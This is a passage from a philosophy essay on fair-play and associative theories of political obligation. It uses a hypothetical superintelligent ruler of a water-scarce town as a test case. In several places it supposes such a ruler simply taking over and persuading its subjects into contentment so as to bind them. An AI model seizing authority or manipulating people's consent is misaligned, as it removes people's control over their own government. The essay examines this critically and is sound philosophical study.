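This case resembles Simmons's inefficient ban on evening watering in that one more defector does no harm, but the two differ in what happens when everyone defects. If all the members in Simmons's example turned on their sprinklers, the pressure would fall, so their restraint produces the benefit, even though they show more restraint than necessary. Similarly, if the aquifer needed only 500 households to hold back and the ruler demanded it of all 1,000, the town would waste $15,000 a month, but a household that ignored the limit would still be benefiting from its neighbors' sacrifices. Simmons objects that such a person "takes advantage of the others, who act in good faith". The obedient households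 in the desalinating town also act in good faith, but their restraint produces no benefit that a defector could take advantage of.

A ruler could blur this distinction by making its help conditional. Suppose it announces that it will shut down the plant unless at least 900 households keep to the pointless limits. Obedience now keeps the water flowing, though only because of the ruler's threat, and a household that ignores the limits relies on the 900 that don't. Prisoners in a work gang face a similar situation if the guards won't feed anyone until the ditch is finished. A prisoner who doesn't dig treats the others unfairly, even if none of them owes the guards anything. The households might owe each other obedience in the same way, but the arrangement would hardly be just, and it would not be wrong for them all to agree to refuse.

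### Compliance and cooperation

Even under a coordinating ruler, it is doubtful whether people who benefit from one another's restraint are cooperating. Simmons thinks that to cooperate, they must be conscious of a common purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Durning objected that mere compliance can produce the same benefits. Suppose that 400 of the 999 obedient households keep to the limit because it is the law and 500 because they fear a fine, while the other 99 have no gardens and would have used little water anyway. Each leaves the same 8 cents' worth of water for each household, so a full aquifer would not show that any of them were cooperating.

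Human police cannot watch everyone, so it is reasonable to reply that a human state would collapse if its members obeyed only under threat. But a superintelligence that detected almost every breach might keep order among people who cared nothing for one another. If breaking the limit always brought a $40 fine, keeping to it would be about $10 cheaper, and an observer could not tell a fair-minded household from a calculating one. No one could free ride either, so the duty of fair play would make a practical difference only where enforcement had gaps.

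Arneson (2011) disputes Simmons's view that people who receive benefits are obligated only if those who produce the benefits have cooperative intentions. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, goes further and drops the requirement of cooperation altogether. Finley imagines Achilles farming near the narrow entrance to a valley. Whenever barbarians attack, he holds them off alone and suffers painful wounds. He would have to fight for his own sake anyway, but his fighting also saves the other farmers. In one version, two farmers each agree to share the burden with him, and neither knows that the other exists. They cannot intend to benefit each other, but Finley thinks each clearly has an obligation to contribute. In another version, Achilles announces that he wishes he could leave the other farmers to the barbarians. Finley thinks they must still compensate him.

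He compares this with buying a hot dog from a vendor who insults his customers and hopes the food will ruin their health. The vendor's ill will does not entitle anyone to leave without paying. The comparison is weak in one respect, because customers choose to approach the cart, whereas the farmers had no choice about whether Achilles would protect them. Finley relies instead on the price people would have agreed to if they could have bargained, but Simmons has no reason to accept this as a substitute for a real choice. The example still answers Durning's objection, which concerns the motives of those who produce a benefit. A household may have given up $30 a month because it feared a fine, but it still gave it up. Only the 99 households without gardens lack a complaint, because they gave up nothing by complying.

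### Seeing the ruler as the source

The motives of the people who benefit also matter. People who think they buy public services from a central authority have not accepted those services in Simmons's strict sense, because they do not see that the benefits come from a cooperative scheme. He observed that any debt they feel is toward the government rather than toward the people around them. He blamed the "centrality and apparent independence of governments" for making political life look so unlike a joint effort.

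A superintelligence would be more central than any parliament and more independent of the people it governed. A household that read its monthly limit on a screen and found clean water in the tap would probably credit the ruler. This would be largely correct under a providing ruler but mistaken under a coordinating one, whose calculations would save no water if everyone ignored them. Even a mistaken belief, however, is enough to prevent the household from accepting the water in Simmons's sense.

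The ruler could easily correct the mistake by stating on each bill that $79.92 of the household's $80 came from its neighbors' restraint. After reading this every month for years, few people could honestly say they thought they were buying water from a machine. Human governments could try something similar, but the benefits of defense or a stable currency are harder to trace to particular people's sacrifices. The objection therefore gives the ruler a reason to explain where the water comes from, but it does not rule out a duty among the households once they understand.

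### Rules that subjects did not make

A more basic difficulty is that Simmons limited the principle of fair play to reasonably democratic communities. He wrote in a footnote that only in such communities can we see politics as a voluntary cooperative venture. If he is right, the principle creates no duty to obey a ruler that nobody elected, however well its subjects understand the scheme.

But his reason concerns whether people take part voluntarily, and in his own example voting does not settle that. Jones voted against the well, lost, and became a participant afterwards, when he went to fetch the water. Someone who willingly relied on his neighbors' restraint would not obviously be less of a participant if nobody had held a vote. He seems to assume in the footnote that a political scheme belongs to its members only if they have some say in its rules.

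There is a good case against this assumption. Hart wrote of people who conduct a joint enterprise according to rules and said nothing about who had to write them. Most citizens live under constitutions that other people drafted before they were born. In *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy*, Tosi (2015) supports the point with a theoretical argument that, in a legal system with an agreed way of identifying valid rules, ordinary participants can cooperate in the relevant sense simply by recognizing the rules as valid. A scheme need not give its members a collective power to change the rules.

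People can also work together while taking orders. *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (Klosko, 2025) describes how the War Production Board, established in 1942, directed the conversion of American industry to war production. Carmakers produced about three million cars in 1941 but only 139 more during the rest of the war. They were plainly part of a common effort, although they did not decide what the country needed. By the same reasoning, households that want the aquifer to last, know what the limit is for and rely on one another to keep to it have a common purpose, even if a superintelligence calculated the limit.

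However, to *conduct* an enterprise is to have some control over it. Rawls contrasted social cooperation with activity that an absolute central authority coordinates by issuing orders, a description that closely fits the coordinating ruler. The carmakers took their orders from a board that answered to an elected government, and citizens who inherit a constitution can usually amend it. The households in the aquifer town have no such control. Even if they all preferred greener gardens and an aquifer that lasted fifty years instead of a hundred, the ruler could overrule them. When the people engaged in an activity cannot change its aim even by unanimous agreement, it looks like the ruler's enterprise, which the ruler uses them to carry out.

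Tosi's version of the argument has a further gap. He thinks ordinary participants need only recognize that the rules are valid because officials regard them as requirements people ought to follow. If the only official is a machine, it is unclear whether anyone has to regard the rules this way. This difficulty largely disappears under a supervising ruler, because human judges and legislators remain in office.

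The objection about control is most convincing when it concerns the law as a whole. People can share the aim of keeping an aquifer full even if they did not choose the limits on water use, and someone who shares that aim and relies on others to serve it cannot easily say that the scheme has nothing to do with him. A common purpose is much harder to find when people have had no say in their inheritance law or criminal code, because they disagree about what such laws should achieve and the ruler has picked an answer for them. Fair play could therefore support duties to follow some of a coordinating ruler's rules without supporting a general duty to obey its law.

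### Benefits that nobody can refuse

The households cannot turn down a fuller aquifer, but Simmons thought people could still accept benefits they cannot avoid. One of his conditions was that they would choose the benefits and burdens together over having neither. A household that would give up $30 to get $80 meets this condition, but one that would rather keep its lawn and risk a dry well does not.

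Emigration gives a person some way to avoid the benefits of an ordinary state, but she would have no way to avoid those of a ruler of the whole planet. Simmons also wrote that people have clearly not accepted benefits that reach them in ways they have no control over at all. His two remarks seem to conflict. They are compatible if a person's willingness can count as a kind of control even when she has no alternative, but that willingness must be her own. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to make almost everyone content with whatever limits it set. If it had produced that contentment to bind them, the contentment would be poor evidence that they had accepted anything.

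Klosko avoids this problem by not requiring acceptance for indispensable goods. He now adds that a scheme can require a particular contribution only if its benefits clearly outweigh the burden of contributing and its collapse would be unacceptable. He contrasts national defense with a public radio station that asks listeners for $10 a month. A listener may reasonably doubt that the programs are worth that much to him, and people could live without the station. A town could not live without drinking water, so on this view the households could have a duty to keep to the ruler's limits even if they had never welcomed them, provided that the scheme also divided the burdens fairly. A rule about the height of garden hedges would be much more like the radio station case.

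### Who decides what is fair

In a real town, restraint would cost some households more than others, though the example has so far assumed equal costs. A market gardener might lose $90 a month by keeping to the limit, leaving her $10 worse off than with no scheme, while a couple in an apartment might lose almost nothing. Even if the ruler sets the limits, someone still has to judge whether they are fair to the gardener.

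Klosko doubts that people can judge this reliably, because they tend to overestimate their own contributions and to think that whatever suits them is fair. But the people who run a scheme have the same weaknesses. He imagines that Clara's neighbors trim the trees on their street and then demand that she paint the firehouse red in return. He thinks the demand is unfair if she would have preferred to do something else, even if the work is no harder than theirs, because the neighbors chose a task they liked and gave her no say. When both sides may be biased and neither can prove its case, Klosko would let everyone vote and require them all to follow the result. He favors a vote because it treats people as equals when they disagree about rules they all need, and he does not claim that the majority is more likely to be right.

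A nonhuman ruler removes some of the difficulties that lead him to this conclusion. It would probably know better than the market gardener what her crop was worth. It bears none of the burden, so it has no share to reduce. Clara's complaint was partly about inequality, since her neighbors had a say and she did not. In the aquifer town nobody has a say, so no household can accuse another of imposing its preferences.

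A better-informed ruler does not replace a procedure that was never meant to find the best-informed answer. Dividing water equally among households favors people who live alone, and dividing it by head favors large families. Some people will think that gardeners should get extra, and others that gardeners should change occupations. Klosko writes that in many disputes of this kind there is in practice "no truth beyond what people feel". A superintelligence could measure those feelings very accurately, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

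Klosko calls accepting an authority's decision against one's own judgment an "epistemic sacrifice" that participants make in order to cooperate. People in a democracy make it when they lose a vote, but under a nonhuman ruler everyone would make it all the time. The subjects would still be equal to one another, which is some support for a duty among them, but none of them would have any share in deciding which values their common rules should reflect. Klosko says that any alternative to democracy will probably treat people unequally, though he leaves a little room for other fair procedures. One such procedure might be for the town to choose between dividing water by household and by head, and for the ruler then to work out the limits. If the ruler made both decisions, the market gardener would have less reason to defer to it than to a vote she had lost, and more reason to trust her own opinion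 that her limit was unfair.

### What the ruler itself could claim

The duties discussed so far are ones that subjects owe each other. Achilles suggests how a ruler might have a claim of its own, since he protects the valley alone and the farmers owe him something for it. A providing ruler also produces an important benefit alone, but unlike Achilles it does not get wounded, and on Finley's account this difference is decisive. Finley holds that a beneficiary owes either what she would have agreed to pay if bargaining had been possible or a share of the producer's costs in proportion to her benefit, whichever is lower. A household might have agreed to pay almost $80 a month for the desalinated water. But if the water costs the ruler nothing, the household's share of the costs is zero, so it owes nothing.

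If the ruler did bear some burden, its subjects' duty would be to help with that burden. Achilles proposes to exchange protection for something like farm goods, and he does not ask to govern the valley. Finley also argues that burdens on artificial agents such as states matter morally only through their connection with something that matters in itself, such as people's well-being. A superintelligence might differ in kind from a state, and whether it could become a participant with burdens of its own is a separate question. As long as it has none, people may owe it thanks for the water it provides, but fairness does not require them to obey it.

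A more promising argument for the ruler's authority starts from its subjects' claims on one another. In *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, Tosi (2017) tries to derive a state's right to govern from the fair-play principle. He treats this right as a bundle of four rights held by a legitimate state: a claim to obedience, a liberty to enforce its laws, a power to change its subjects' rights and duties, and an immunity that prevents subjects from taking these rights away except by the proper procedures.

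The power to change people's duties is the hardest to explain, because a new law has to bind people before it has benefited anyone. William Edmundson, whose objection Tosi answers, imagines a state that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour when drivers have settled on 65. Fairness to other drivers then requires driving at 65. If drivers had settled on 55, fairness would require 55, but because other drivers were doing it, not because the state commanded it. On this view, the ruler of the aquifer town can only make suggestions. If it announced a strict limit and the households all followed a slightly looser one, fairness would require each household to keep only to the looser one.

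Tosi replies that people who benefit from a scheme owe it to the others to submit to its rules as a whole, including rules about who may change the rest. Suppose neighbors share a well, and a rule lets one resident assign emergency repairs. Tosi argues that anyone he picks fairly has a duty to do the work, even though nobody has yet benefited from that repair. The resident's power derives from the neighbors' claims on one another. In a state, a lawbreaker commits two wrongs. He treats the other members unfairly, and he disobeys whoever the rules give a right to obedience, which Tosi says could be a legislature, a monarch or some other office.

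Nothing in this derivation seems to require the resident to drink from the well. The neighbors could give the same power to a plumber from the next town, and anyone the plumber picked would be just as wrong to refuse. Tosi writes of rights belonging to people who hold positions in the scheme, but someone can hold a position without sharing in the benefits or the burdens. A superintelligence is in one respect easier to accommodate than a monarch who uses the well, because it takes none of the water. A monarch who drank from the well but never helped to maintain it would be taking an unfair share, which would weaken the fairness on which his authority depended.

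The account does require a group of subjects with claims on one another. A providing ruler would have no authority on this basis, because its subjects owe each other no restraint from which its rights could derive. The difficulty for a coordinating ruler is that a superintelligence might have written the rule that puts it in charge, whereas the neighbors gave the plumber her power. Tosi concedes that fair play may not explain how a state first acquires authority. He suggests that a state might grow out of a small group that set up its own scheme, or that another principle, such as consent, might account for its initial authority. Neither suggestion helps a superintelligence that simply takes over. Perhaps its authority could develop later, after households had relied on one another for decades to follow the limits it set. But they would owe each other submission only to rules that the others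 had submitted to, and people who could never have removed the ruler may have had its power imposed on them without submitting to it in the relevant sense.

Treating the rules as a single package also gives a ruler a lot of freedom. The limits leave each household with a gain of $50 a month. Suppose the ruler adds a pointless curfew that costs each household $30 a month. On its own, the curfew would fail the same test as the pointless limits in the desalinating town. But the whole package still leaves every household $20 better off than having no scheme, and burdens them all equally, so on Tosi's account the curfew might well bind. He accepts that a new directive can make a scheme so unfair that it no longer changes people's duties, and he counts being told what to do as a burden. Even so, a ruler could use up most of what people gain from one another's restraint before it lost its authority.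 This is a reason to consider rules separately when they can work without each other, so that the water limits would still bind but the curfew would need its own justification.

The immunity in Tosi's bundle would make a nonhuman ruler hard to dismiss. Tosi argues that subjects can end the state's authority over them only by discharging their debt of fairness, unless the rules give them some other means. This is convincing when one household wants to release itself from limits that the other 999 still observe, but less so if all 1,000 agree to release each other and set their own limit. The ruler's claim to obedience derives from what the households owe one another, so once they forgive those debts, the ruler has nothing left to enforce on grounds of fairness, even if its rules never provided for such an agreement.

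## Associative obligations and what makes a community

Fair play gives the households of the desalinating town no duty to limit their pumping. But their members may still be relatives, friends or fellow citizens, and most people think such relationships bring duties of their own, which Dworkin called associative duties.

When a man's sister falls ill, he has a duty to help her that he does not have to every sick person in the city. He did not choose her as his sister, and he does not need to work out whether she has done more for him than his neighbors have. Horton argues in the second part of *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations* (2007) that it can be enough that she is his sister. Friendship is more voluntary, but Dworkin pointed out in *Law's Empire* (1986) that it grows through many choices and events, none of which people think of as binding them, rather than through a single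 deliberate commitment like joining a club. Faggion (2020), in *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations*, quotes Dworkin's definition of associative obligations as "the special responsibilities social practice attaches to membership in some biological or social group". Citizenship is closer to family than to friendship in that most people acquire it at birth.

Associative duties are part of the role itself. Someone who recognized no duties to a friend would hardly be a friend. Local custom settles much of what these duties require, so grown children might owe their parents a weekly phone call in one society and a room in the house in another.

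If a man can owe something to a sister he never agreed to have, perhaps he can also owe something to fellow citizens he never agreed to join. Such duties are owed to one's own society, so a Norwegian who admires Portuguese law does not owe them to Portugal. Membership also offers an explanation of why people should obey the law. Samuel Scheffler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks membership gives people reasons to do their share, as defined by the group's norms and ideals. In a political society, the law defines much of that share.

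Feeling like a member is not enough to create an obligation, however. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, gives the example of a housewife who feels obligated to wait on her husband hand and foot and to have no life of her own. She has no such obligation, and citizens could be mistaken about their own obligations in the same way. A theory of associative obligation therefore has to explain which memberships create real duties.

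### Dworkin's true community

Dworkin reached associative obligation partly by elimination. He thought a state could hardly ever be entitled to force people to comply with its decisions unless they had an obligation to obey. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dworkin, selection from Law's Empire* reconstructs the argument, he then rejected the other explanations of that obligation because consent is too rarely free, a natural duty of justice does not tie people closely enough to one community, and fair play would bind people who never sought its benefits. That left associative obligations, which people have without choosing them and owe only to certain others.

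In *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, Waldron (2019) describes Dworkin's argument as a long series of necessary conditions and remarks that "There isn't a sufficient condition in sight." If Waldron is right, Dworkin showed at most that a state lacks legitimate authority unless its people form the right kind of community, not that people in such a community must obey. In *Associative Political Obligation as Community Integrity*, Brewer-Davis (2015) attributes to Dworkin the stronger claim that the duties members recognize bind them once their community meets his conditions. The first step of Dworkin's argument is also doubtful, because a right to govern need not include a right to be obeyed.

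Dworkin began with the "bare" community, a group that social practice treats as capable of having associative obligations because of birth, territory or some other shared history. Brothers and sisters are a bare community, and so are the citizens of a country. People born on a Tuesday are not a bare community, because no social practice treats their shared day of birth as a bond. A bare community becomes a "true" one, whose obligations are genuine, only if its members' attitude to what they owe each other meets four conditions.

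1. The duties are special. Members owe them to one another and not equally to everyone.
2. The duties are personal. They run directly from each member to each other member, not only to the group as a whole.
3. The duties express a general concern for the wellbeing of the other members. They can therefore go beyond anything the members have spelled out in advance.
4. The concern is equal. A group may have ranks and different roles, but its members must suppose that these are equally in everyone's interests.

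Few groups fully meet all these conditions, and Dworkin thought it was enough for a community to come close. He also held that a thoroughly unjust group creates no genuine duties, whatever its members believe.

Dworkin's conditions require concern to be part of the best interpretation of what a group does, whatever its members feel. A country of fifty million people, most of whom will never meet, could therefore meet them. Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, cites his statement that the conditions are not "psychological" and that members need not love one another or even know who the others are. Suppose a county runs a school bus to its most remote farms, at great expense for each child. The taxpayers may grumble, and few of them could name a child on the bus, but the practice still makes most sense as an expression of the idea that every child in the county matters equally.

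An interpretation of this kind has to fit what people actually do. Among those that fit, Dworkin preferred the one that shows the practice in its best light. Some communities fail the first requirement. If the bus never went to the district where immigrants live, equal concern would be a poor interpretation of the county's practice, even if residents spoke warmly of one another.

### Accident, rulebook and principle

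Dworkin compared three models of how people might understand their political community, to see which could meet the four conditions. The farmers in a dry valley can illustrate all three.

In the first model, the farmers regard their association as an accident of geography. They help one another when it is convenient, but they would just as readily help people in the next valley if that did more good. They fail the first condition because they do not think they owe each other anything special. Brewer-Davis compares such people to two trees, which stand in some relation to each other but can hardly be said to *have* a relationship.

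In the second model, the rulebook, the farmers have agreed on rules, and each accepts a special duty to the others to follow them, but they think they owe each other nothing more. Suppose the rules limit how much each farm may pump from its wells. One farmer keeps to his limit but digs a channel that diverts the stream before it reaches his neighbor. No rule mentions channels, so he has done nothing wrong by this community's standards. Brewer-Davis likens this attitude to that of taxpayers who use every loophole. The rulebook model fails the third condition because the farmers' duties do not come from any general concern for one another.

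In the third model, a community of principle, the farmers think their rules express principles they share. The neighbor can now complain that the limit on pumping rests on a principle, perhaps that nobody may take water others depend on, and that this principle also covers the channel. The man who dug it may answer that she has misunderstood the principle. They can disagree about what it requires and still belong to a community of principle, just as two citizens committed to equality can disagree about affirmative action.

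Dworkin thought only this third model met all four conditions. The duties are special because the principles come from the community's own history. They are personal and express concern because one member can appeal to the principles directly against another, even where the rulebook doesn't cover the case. The concern is equal because everyone can appeal to the same principles.

Actual politics does not always look like this. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes suggest that a political community ideally finds compromises among people with different interests and moral commitments, and that the rulebook model captures some of this. A citizen who thinks a tax law expresses only a bargain between two parties, and no principle, may still think she ought to keep the bargain. Dworkin could agree that she has this duty, but it would be more like a contractual duty than a duty of membership.

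The principles can serve this purpose only if they are consistent. Dworkin calls this requirement integrity, which means that law must be made and applied as if it expressed one coherent set of principles. He took the idea from personal morality, in which we admire people who live by their convictions even when we think those convictions are wrong. In politics, a government that uses a principle to justify how it treats some citizens must extend the same principle to the rest.

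Dworkin's main illustration is the "checkerboard" statute. Suppose a country is evenly divided over abortion, and its legislature compromises by prohibiting abortion only for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin thought such a law might be fair, because it gives each side an equal share of influence. Each side might even think it more just than a complete victory for the other side. Yet almost everyone would reject it. His explanation was that the state would have to endorse a principle to justify half of the law and deny that principle to justify the other half.

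Westmoreland thinks justice alone is enough to condemn the statute. The statute looks just only if justice means minimizing the total number of injustices, and that view would also let a state convict an innocent person to prevent several worse wrongs. Dworkin accepted nothing like this elsewhere. If Westmoreland is right, the best-known argument for integrity does not show that integrity is a separate value.

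The objection does not affect a second use of integrity, which sometimes requires judges to follow past decisions they consider mistaken. A judge may think earlier courts were too generous to flood victims but still award the next victim compensation on the same principle. Waldron sees in this a respect for people we disagree with, but he adds that Dworkin never properly explained why treating people as equals should require it. He also notes that Dworkin wrote less and less about the argument after 1986. When Dworkin discussed a parent's reasons for following a family's past practice in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he mentioned fair play, fair notice and a fair distribution of authority, but did not repeat his earlier argument. Waldron allows that the change may be partly one of terminology.

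### Whether a community must be a good one

Brewer-Davis argues that Dworkin's four conditions separate good communities from bad ones, whereas a theory of associative obligation has to separate communities from mere collections of people. She draws a comparison with contracts, which can be regrettable, and even harm one of the parties, but are still binding if the parties agreed to them knowingly and voluntarily.

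She gives counterexamples to three of the conditions. A town may ask residents without children to pay higher property taxes for its schools. They seem to owe this to the town as a whole, although Dworkin wanted duties to run between individual members so that a group could not sacrifice some members for the others. People living under a tyrant may owe it to one another to obey laws that show no concern for them if disobedience would bring collective punishment. A woman whose father has always valued his sons more than his daughters may still have a duty to care for him when he is old.

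The tyrant case is the least convincing. A foreign visitor would have the same reason not to get everyone punished, so the duty does not seem to depend on membership. The father case is harder to answer. Dworkin could say that the family is close enough to a true community in other ways, but he would then have to admit that some duties survive without equal concern.

Brewer-Davis keeps associative obligation and integrity but drops the four conditions. She thinks integrity explains what makes a group an association. People with the same eyeglass prescription share no scheme of principle, so they are not an association. The members of a rulebook community are not an association either. She says that if a husband and wife each did only what the law of marriage required, it "would not be a marriage at all".

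Her account lets members reject some unjust duties without appealing to any outside standard. A slaveholding society that professed the equality of all people contradicted itself, and integrity required it to change its practices. But this argument works only where a society professes equality, since a consistently racist state would have no such contradiction to correct. It is also doubtful whether every real community has a scheme of principle. In the first part of *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations* (2006), Horton finds it odd to attribute one to a family or a group of neighbors, since part of being a good neighbor may be leaving other people alone.

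### What a political community is good for

Horton requires less of a political community than Dworkin does. He thinks it must be valuable to its members, but that the value can be quite basic. Because people differ in their beliefs and interests, even those of good will get into disputes. They need some body that can make common rules, settle disagreements about them and enforce the results. Horton calls the order and security this provides the "generic good" of a polity. Without them, people could not trust one another enough to build much else.

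A polity can provide this good without being democratic or just. Horton rejects the condition of equal concern, pointing out that most polities in history have been unequal, yet many kept their members reasonably secure. He does not think that people have political obligations in those states that are too weak or too brutal to do even this. He also says he would not want to rely on his argument for societies radically different from a modern state.

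According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scheffler thinks the value of membership also depends on what the society is like and on whether its institutions are just. He thinks that belonging to a political society can be valuable in itself, as a friendship is, and not only for what it provides. This would matter if something other than a polity could keep people safe, a possibility Horton leaves open. On Horton's account, such a provider would compete with the polity to provide the safety that makes a polity valuable. Scheffler could say that people who lost their political society had lost something even if they were just as safe.

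Scheffler's position is harder to establish. Most people can say what is good about friendship apart from its usefulness, but it is less obvious what they would say about belonging to the same state. Some might mention governing themselves together, or taking responsibility for a common history. According to the encyclopedia, associative theorists have concentrated on membership and said relatively little about what makes political association valuable.

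### How people become members

Order is valuable wherever it exists, so its value cannot explain why a person owes obedience to her own polity in particular. Horton's explanation has an objective and a subjective side. Objectively, established conventions make people members, usually because of where they were born or who their parents are, regardless of how they feel. Subjectively, members identify with the polity and acknowledge a common political authority. They see the government as acting in their name, and may be proud or ashamed of what it does.

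A person can identify with a polity without approving of it, as Horton notes of the familiar insider who is devoted to a group and forever critical of it. But someone who has the status of a member may not identify with the polity at all, or may identify with a different one, as many supporters of secession do. Horton admits that his account gives no clear answer about the obligations of such people, and he considers this a strength because actual political relations are messy.

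Manson (2014), in *Are associative political obligations possible?*, thinks the comparison between states and families breaks down because people find it very hard not to see themselves as someone's child or sibling, with the duties that go with it, but can quite easily stop identifying with a state in the way that would obligate them. If so, associative political obligations are possible, but too few people may have them to support a general duty to obey.

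Simmons has the opposite worry, that people who do identify with their polity may simply have been taught to. Horton replies that upbringing does not make a belief false, and that when many thoughtful people in different cultures believe they have political obligations, the burden is on Simmons to show that they are wrong. This reply is reasonable, but it is less reassuring when the government that benefits from the belief has also controlled what people could read and hear.

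Gilbert relies on joint commitment rather than identification. She thinks that people form a social group, or "plural subject", when they are jointly committed to doing something as a body. Suppose two people are out on a walk together. If one turns back without a word, the other can complain, although neither promised to finish the walk. Gilbert thinks that the members of a political society can be jointly committed to upholding its institutions in a similar way. The commitment requires no explicit agreement, and it immediately gives the parties obligations to one another. But it has to exist as a matter of social fact. Fossen (2025) notes in *Membership, Political Obligation, and Practical Judgment* that Gilbert does not assume that everyone who counts as a citizen of a so-called nation is party to such a commitment.

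Simmons objects that going along with a government is not a commitment to anyone, even if others come to rely on it. In his example, the housewives of Königsberg set their clocks by the philosopher Immanuel Kant's punctual daily walk. They could reasonably expect him to appear, but he did not owe it to them. Simmons thinks fellow citizens are more like Kant and the housewives than like two people on a walk together.

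Horton replies that impersonal expectations can create duties. In English law, if a farmer lets people walk across his land for long enough, the public may acquire a right of way. Horton thinks moral duties could arise similarly, and that the habit of obeying the law might be an example. The comparison gives Gilbert only limited support. The farmer's silence matters largely because he could have turned the walkers back, whereas many citizens have no comparable way to show that they are not committed. Horton also objects that Gilbert does not present the resulting obligations as moral ones, which he thinks leaves it unclear why anyone should feel bound by them.

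Massimo Renzo holds that we occupy even our family and political roles voluntarily, in a sense, as long as "we could have stepped out of them if we had wanted". Fossen explains that for Renzo, people become members by coming to identify with a role and endorse it over time, and their membership then gives them obligations. People whom a state oppresses, and who cannot leave their role without unreasonable hardship, are not members in this sense and owe the state nothing.

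The obvious objection is that Renzo's account is a form of consent theory. Renzo answers that endorsement is only a condition of membership, and that the obligation comes from membership itself. One could say the same of marriage, which requires consent, but a man visits his wife in hospital because she is his wife, not because of what he said at the wedding. The comparison may concede too much to the objection, though, since the husband did consent, and Renzo requires only that a person could have left.

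Fossen argues that associative theorists treat membership too much as a settled fact. When a woman's friends ask her to join a protest to bring down the government, telling her that she has endorsed her citizenship in the past does not help much, since she has to decide whether to keep endorsing it. Her official status as a citizen does not settle the matter either. Malcolm X had that status when he said, "No, I am not an American", denying that he had ever truly belonged to the community. Conversely, an immigrant without papers who has lived and paid taxes in a country for years may think of herself as a member.

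A defender of Renzo could answer that people may be wrong about their own membership, just as they may be wrong about whether they are in love. But that answer requires a standard of membership besides people's own attitudes, and associative theorists disagree about what that standard should be.

### Fellow citizens as strangers

Critics of all these accounts have doubted whether political membership resembles family or friendship closely enough. Christopher Heath Wellman questions whether associative obligations exist even within families. Diane Jeske accepts that intimate relationships create special duties, but thinks they do so because the people involved know, understand and care about each other as individuals. Citizens of a modern state lack these ties, and she writes that we would have to stretch the notion of a relationship "beyond recognition" to include them.

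Horton replies that people often do care about their fellow citizens, if less intensely. Many accept that they should pay taxes to support compatriots who would otherwise be destitute, and some are ashamed when strangers in their own country live in misery. Scheffler replies more generally that even if love is essential to what is good about being a parent, it does not follow that every valuable relationship needs something like it. Colleagues who have worked together for years can owe each other loyalty without being close.

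These replies show that intimacy is not always necessary. They do not show that political duties can be as extensive as those of a family, which is the point of Westmoreland's objection to Dworkin. Family members can have open-ended duties because real affection and a shared history keep those duties reasonable. Westmoreland observes that a couple is finished as a community once their prenuptial agreement comes into effect. Law has elaborate procedures, written reasons and penalties because it governs people who lack such ties. Dworkin keeps the open-ended duties of a family but does not require the feelings that make them bearable. Westmoreland fears that people would then press unlimited claims on strangers, and that others would organize to make their own claims first.

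Dworkin could answer that integrity limits such claims, because a citizen can appeal only to principles that fit the community's existing law. This gives some protection, but how much depends on how freely judges may interpret the law. Westmoreland thinks that in cases about constitutional rights, Dworkin's ideal judge can find almost any principle he considers just.

### Whether membership does the work

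Richard Dagger's more fundamental objection is that membership alone cannot create a duty to obey. Some families are so abusive that their members have no duty to follow the rules, and the same is surely true of some states. Associative theorists therefore add a requirement, such as Dworkin's equal concern or Horton's order and security. But if the duty exists only when that requirement is met, Dagger suspects that the requirement explains the duty and membership does not. Simmons and Wellman similarly argue that associative theories end up relying on an outside principle, such as consent, fair play or a natural duty of justice.

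Horton's first reply resembles Tosi's point about the hired killer. Immoral promises do not lead anyone to conclude that promises never create obligations, so an exception for evil groups does not by itself refute the theory. But a person who promises has done something that explains why he is bound, and the critics object that a person merely born into a group has not.

A second reply distinguishes what creates a duty from what can prevent it. A promise made at gunpoint does not bind, but the absence of threats does not create the duty to keep other promises. Similarly, injustice might prevent membership from creating duties without justice being the source of those duties. The Norwegian's case gives this some support. Portugal may treat all its members with equal concern, but he has no citizen's duties there. He would have them if he were a member, so these duties seem to depend on membership.

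Simmons could reply that the duty comes from justice and that membership only identifies which institutions it applies to. The two sides would then agree in nearly every case about who must obey. They would still disagree about a secure but unjust state, because Horton thinks its members can owe it something that a natural duty of justice could not explain.

Some associative theorists hold that the further requirement is already part of the role itself. For example, a man who complains that his brother has neglected him is appealing to what a brother ought to be. The encyclopedia describes a version of this view on which fairness and respect are part of the concept of a citizen, so people whom a state exploits share no real citizenship with their oppressors and owe it no obedience. This avoids Dagger's unwelcome result, but it comes close to settling the question by definition. People who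 live under unjust governments usually want to know whether they must obey, and it does not help them to learn that the answer depends on whether they count as citizens in the ideal sense.

### From membership to obeying the law

Even if fellow citizens have special duties to one another, obedience to law may not be among them. Families do not generally depend on obedience once the children have grown up. Friends can owe each other candor, and citizens might similarly owe their country protest when its laws are bad. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, a political community easily survives undiscovered lawbreaking, whereas a friendship hardly survives disloyalty, even if the friend never finds out.

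Faggion argues that associative obligations cannot account for precise moral duties. Simmons similarly argues that communal duties are usually vague, whereas people know fairly exactly what their political obligations require. Horton answers that political obligations are often vague too, and include more than obeying the law. He may be right about how people think, but his answer weakens the claim that membership explains the duty to obey the law as such. Brewer-Davis accepts this consequence. She thinks that when laws conflict with the community's principles, members may best honor their obligations by breaking those laws.

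Faggion's most serious charge is that Dworkin's own theory of law prevents him from justifying political obligation. The article's title alludes to *Justice for Hedgehogs*, in which Dworkin defended the unity of law and morality. One way to develop the charge starts from his view that people find out what the law is by looking for the principles that best fit and justify the community's past decisions. Each citizen must ultimately identify these principles for himself. A citizen who asks whether she must obey a harsh eviction law therefore has to decide what the law requires, and her moral judgment is part of that decision. If she concludes that the best principles protect the tenant, she can refuse to enforce the eviction and say that she is being faithful to the law. But a duty to obey was supposed to give her a reason to comply even against her own moral judgment.

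Dworkin has a partial reply. Anyone interpreting the law must fit her interpretation to past decisions, so she cannot simply replace a clear statute with the one she would have preferred. The duty to obey would then have force where past decisions are clear and much less where they are open to dispute.

Westmoreland thinks fair play gives a better account of why citizens of a reasonably just state should obey. Dworkin had rejected it, partly because he agreed with Nozick that people do not owe anything for benefits they never requested, such as a philosophy lecture broadcast from a truck outside the house. He also thought the principle was unclear about what counts as benefiting. It could mean being better off than under any other government, a standard almost no state meets, or only being better off than with no political society at all, which almost every state meets.

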